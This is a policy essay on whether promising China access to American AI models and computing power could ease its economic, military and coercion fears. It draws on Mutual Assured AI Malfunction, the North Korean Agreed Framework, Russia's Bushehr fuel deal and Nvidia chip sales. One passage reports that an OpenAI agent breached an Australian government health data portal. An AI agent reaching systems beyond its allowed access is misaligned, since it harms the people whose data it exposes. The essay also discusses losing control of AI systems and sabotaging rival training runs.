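Access could remove most of a rival's economic fear, provided it included enough computing power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's economic power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A Chinese carmaker with the same AI model as an American competitor, but a tenth of the computing power, would still fall behind. A guarantee would therefore have to cover the amount and price of computing power as well as access to the model.

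A rival's military fears that a state with better AI could surprise it with new weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also disable their nuclear forces, perhaps by finding their submarines and mobile missile launchers. Guaranteed access to AI for civilian work, such as shipyard accounting, would not ease a Chinese general's fear for the country's submarines.

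Access would make the fear of coercion worse, because the supplier could threaten to withdraw it. A rival has to plan for a serious quarrel with Washington, which an ally can hope never to have. In the earlier model of the recipient's choice, a recipient that would suffer moderate harm from a cut-off could tolerate a yearly cut-off risk of up to about 4 per cent. A Chinese planner who takes the possibility of war over Taiwan seriously would find it hard to put the risk that low.

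Guaranteed access would not protect other states from accidents. If an American developer loses control of a system, the damage may reach countries that never used it. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is a close US ally with ordinary access to American models, but that access did not protect it.

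### A weaker version and the full one

A supplier would naturally offer a rival the civilian version of a model, with filters against hacking and weapons work. The rival would know that American agencies had the unfiltered version and perhaps a newer model. Its armed forces couldn't safely use the civilian version even for routine planning, because their questions would pass through American servers.

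Full access would remove the military fear only if the rival received the strongest models at the same time as the Pentagon and ran them on machines it controlled. The United States would then lose its lead in models, though it might keep one in chips. Few American officials would consider this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads relations with China, has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

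An offer between these two would be to release each model to the rival after a fixed delay. This would limit how far the rival fell behind in models, but it would reassure the rival only if the delay were too short for the leader to gain a decisive advantage. If AI starts to speed up its own development, even a few months might be too long. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year, so a six-month delay would amount to five years of progress at the earlier rate.

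### Acting before the balance shifts

A state that expects to become permanently weaker may act while it still can. This is the commitment problem on a larger scale, because the stronger state can't reliably promise to show restraint once nobody can resist it. The usual example is Japan in 1941. It bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States, and after the United States cut off the supply that summer, Japanese leaders chose to attack before their reserves ran down.

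Hendrycks and colleagues apply the argument to AI. A state that races towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, endangers its rivals. Everyone may suffer if it loses control of the system, and it can dictate terms if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it finishes, and each state's knowledge that others would do this deters it from racing. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

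They expect a rival to begin with espionage and then covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to tamper with training data. If that failed, the rival could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet and, in the extreme case, bomb the site. They think covert attacks would be fairly easy, partly because training runs also fail by themselves, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary fault.

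The argument relies on historical analogies, not all of which support it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never attacked. Israel and the United States did sabotage Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran was much weaker and could do little in return. China would be attacking a stronger, nuclear-armed power, and would need to know which project to attack and when. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability depends on whether each side can observe and sabotage the other's projects well enough. A rival that knows little about the work in American laboratories might attack too early, or not at all.

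An access promise can change this calculation, but only at the margin. Suppose the rival thinks there is a chance *q* that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, which would do it harm *H*. Sabotage would prevent this with probability *s* but bring retaliation costing *K*. The leader would also end the rival's access, which is worth *B*. Sabotage then pays if

*sqH* > *K* + *B*.

The table uses invented figures, with *s* at 0.5, *H* at 100 and *K* at 10.

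| Situation | *q* | *B* | Gain from sabotage | Cost | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 0.30 | 0 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Civilian access that the rival trusts | 0.30 | 6 | 15 | 16 | No, narrowly |
| Civilian access with an even chance of a cut-off anyway | 0.30 | 3 | 15 | 13 | Yes |
| Trusted civilian access while the lead grows | 0.40 | 6 | 20 | 16 | Yes |
| Full access, including military models | 0.05 | 6 | 2.5 | 16 | No |

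Civilian access gives the rival something to lose, but it doesn't reduce the danger the rival fears. It may increase that danger, because American developers would spend their Chinese customers' fees on the next model. In the second row, a rise in *q* from 0.30 to 0.33 would make sabotage worthwhile again. Only full access, which a leader is least willing to give, lowers *q* substantially.

The calculation leaves out the rival's alternatives to sabotage. A government that fears the American lead would probably first spend more on its own models, steal American ones or try to negotiate. These alternatives make sabotage less likely than the table suggests, whether or not the rival has access.

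### Reactors and oil for North Korea

The United States has tried before to trade supplies for an adversary's restraint. Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and promised to dismantle it eventually. In return, it was to get two light-water reactors with a combined capacity of 2,000 megawatts and, until the first was finished, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The reactors would have needed imported enriched fuel, so North Korea would have replaced a programme it controlled with one that depended on foreign suppliers.

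The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium led by the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, was responsible for delivering both the oil and the reactors. The oil depended on money that American officials had to find every year, and its annual cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The reactors fell far behind schedule. KEDO had planned to complete the first in 2003, but workers poured its first concrete only in August 2002, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. By then it was unlikely to run before 2008.

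In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil deliveries starting in December. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants. It expelled the international inspectors by the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

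The United States said North Korea had cheated first, by accepting oil for freezing one nuclear programme while it built another. North Korea replied that the United States had already broken the agreement. It said the reactors were years late, the United States had not given the promised formal assurance against nuclear attack, and President Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. Both accounts have some support. North Korea showed American visitors a working centrifuge plant in 2010, which suggests the United States had good reason to suspect a second programme in 2002, though not that every claim about its progress was right. The reactor delays are documented, although North Korea's own conduct caused some of them.

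The supply helped keep North Korea from making new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, North Korea could otherwise have made enough there for a significant number of weapons. But while oil and electricity eased an energy shortage, they did not address the leaders' fear of an American attack. When KEDO stopped the oil, North Korea lost one of its main benefits from the freeze, and the freeze ended within weeks. Cutting off a rival may therefore end the restraint that the supply was meant to secure.

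### Russian fuel for Bushehr

In the second case, the supplier and recipient were on better terms. German engineers had left a nuclear power station at Bushehr, on Iran's coast, unfinished after the 1979 revolution. Russia later agreed to complete it, and in February 2005 agreed to supply its fuel for ten years. The United States had opposed the project for years because a reactor's used fuel contains plutonium.

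Russia and Iran dealt with the plutonium by agreeing that the used fuel would go back to Russia. Iran rejected this clause at first, and Vladimir Putin told Bush that Russia would stop helping Iran if the fuel didn't come back, according to RIA Novosti (2005). Iran then accepted the clause, agreed to pay for the returns and allowed international seals on the fresh fuel, and Washington dropped its opposition. But the first return was about ten years away, and critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Iran Sign Pacts on Nuclear Plant* feared that Iran might leave the treaty in the meantime and keep the fuel.

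Russia had agreed to send fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor by March 2007, according to Kerr's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor*. The 82 tonnes arrived late, between December 2007 and January 2008, and engineers began loading the fuel in August 2010. Both Russia and Bush argued that the delivery meant Iran had no need to enrich uranium itself. World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor* quotes Bush as saying "there's no need for them to learn how to enrich".

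Iran continued to enrich uranium. Its officials could point to Eurodif, which never delivered any enriched uranium to Iran even though Iran had bought a stake in it in the 1970s. An enrichment programme also gave Iran bargaining power and the option of a weapon, which imported fuel could not provide. The Bushehr arrangement therefore reassured the governments worried about Iran much more than it reassured Iran.

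AI has no close equivalent to returning used fuel. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies and ship them away, but a laboratory that has distilled an American model keeps the benefit. American officials and companies already accuse Chinese developers of doing this systematically, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. The fuel-return rule that made Bushehr acceptable to Washington therefore could not do the same for a similar AI deal.

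### American chips that China discouraged its companies from buying

Since 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, and Nvidia has designed weaker ones to fit the rules. American AI developers don't sell their models there either. OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A Chinese customer would also need Beijing's cooperation, because providers must register AI services with the government before offering them to the public.

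The closest test of whether China wants revocable access came in July 2025, when the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was keeping its best chips back and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors, citing calls in Congress for tracking features and claims that the chips could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 had backdoors. Chinese officials then discouraged companies in China from buying it, and in September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop ordering another weakened Nvidia chip.

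Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in December 2025, "We can't degrade chips that we sell to China; they won't accept that", according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). He was unsure whether China would accept even the H200, a considerably stronger chip that Washington agreed to license soon afterwards. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and Bessent reported "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

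China's stated security concern may be sincere, but refusing Nvidia's chips also gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. ByteDance has used Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia, and smugglers find buyers in China, so Chinese companies wanted American computing power and their government held them back at home. This is what one would expect if companies worry most about economic harm and officials worry most about coercion. An access guarantee to China would therefore have to satisfy the Chinese government, however much Chinese companies would pay for it.

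China has also made its own offers, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Its developers publish open-weight models that other countries can keep. The Soviet Union took a similar course in the 1950s, when it began helping its own allies after opposing Atoms for Peace. A government that presents itself as the safer supplier would weaken its case by relying on American models. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times also expect further American restrictions to speed up China's self-sufficiency. That gives China a reason to refuse access even on good terms, because buying American models would take orders from the companies it wants to build up.

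### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. According to a Fudan University analysis, the talks were likely to cover export controls because trade negotiators were leading them. But when the negotiators met in New York on 20 September, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls weren't on the agenda for AI.

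At the summit in Washington that week, the two governments agreed to a standing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither commitment gives China models or chips. The tariff deal made at the same time covers $30 billion of goods in each direction, but only "non-sensitive" ones such as toys, small appliances and farm products. Xi came closest to raising access when he told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Nobody has reported an American offer in response.

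On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

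The talks therefore dealt mainly with accidents, and a little with military use, while access became more restricted. A channel for reporting incidents addresses a fear that access can't remove, and both sides can use it without trusting each other to keep supplying AI. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

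### The best case for a partial guarantee

A partial guarantee could still be worth offering if the rival is close to indifferent between waiting and acting. In the table, trusted civilian access was just enough to make sabotage a worse option than waiting. For this to work, the supplier has to convince the rival that access will last while relations are bad, but it doesn't have to remove the rival's military fear.

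Unlike most U.S. allies, China can retaliate if its access is withdrawn. The United States is still asking it for more reliable shipments of rare earths and other critical minerals, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). An agreement that tied computing power to minerals would give each side something to withhold if the other stopped delivering. Such a deal might be more credible than a one-sided promise to a friendly country, but it would also leave both economies exposed if a crisis over Taiwan ended all trade at once.

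Regular use of American models might also correct exaggerated fears. A government that can test its rival's products has less reason to assume the worst about them. But it would learn nothing about unreleased models, which are the source of the fear of a sudden breakthrough.

The Agreed Framework suggests the more modest aim of gaining time. It left North Korea's fear of attack in place and ended badly, but it kept the plutonium plants closed for eight years. A few years would be valuable in AI too, if the two governments used them to agree on inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to tell a destabilising project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, partly so that nobody attacks the data centre by mistake. Access for Chinese hospitals and factories could accompany an agreement on inspections. Without that agreement, Beijing would still have to guess what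 American developers were training in the data centres that served those customers.
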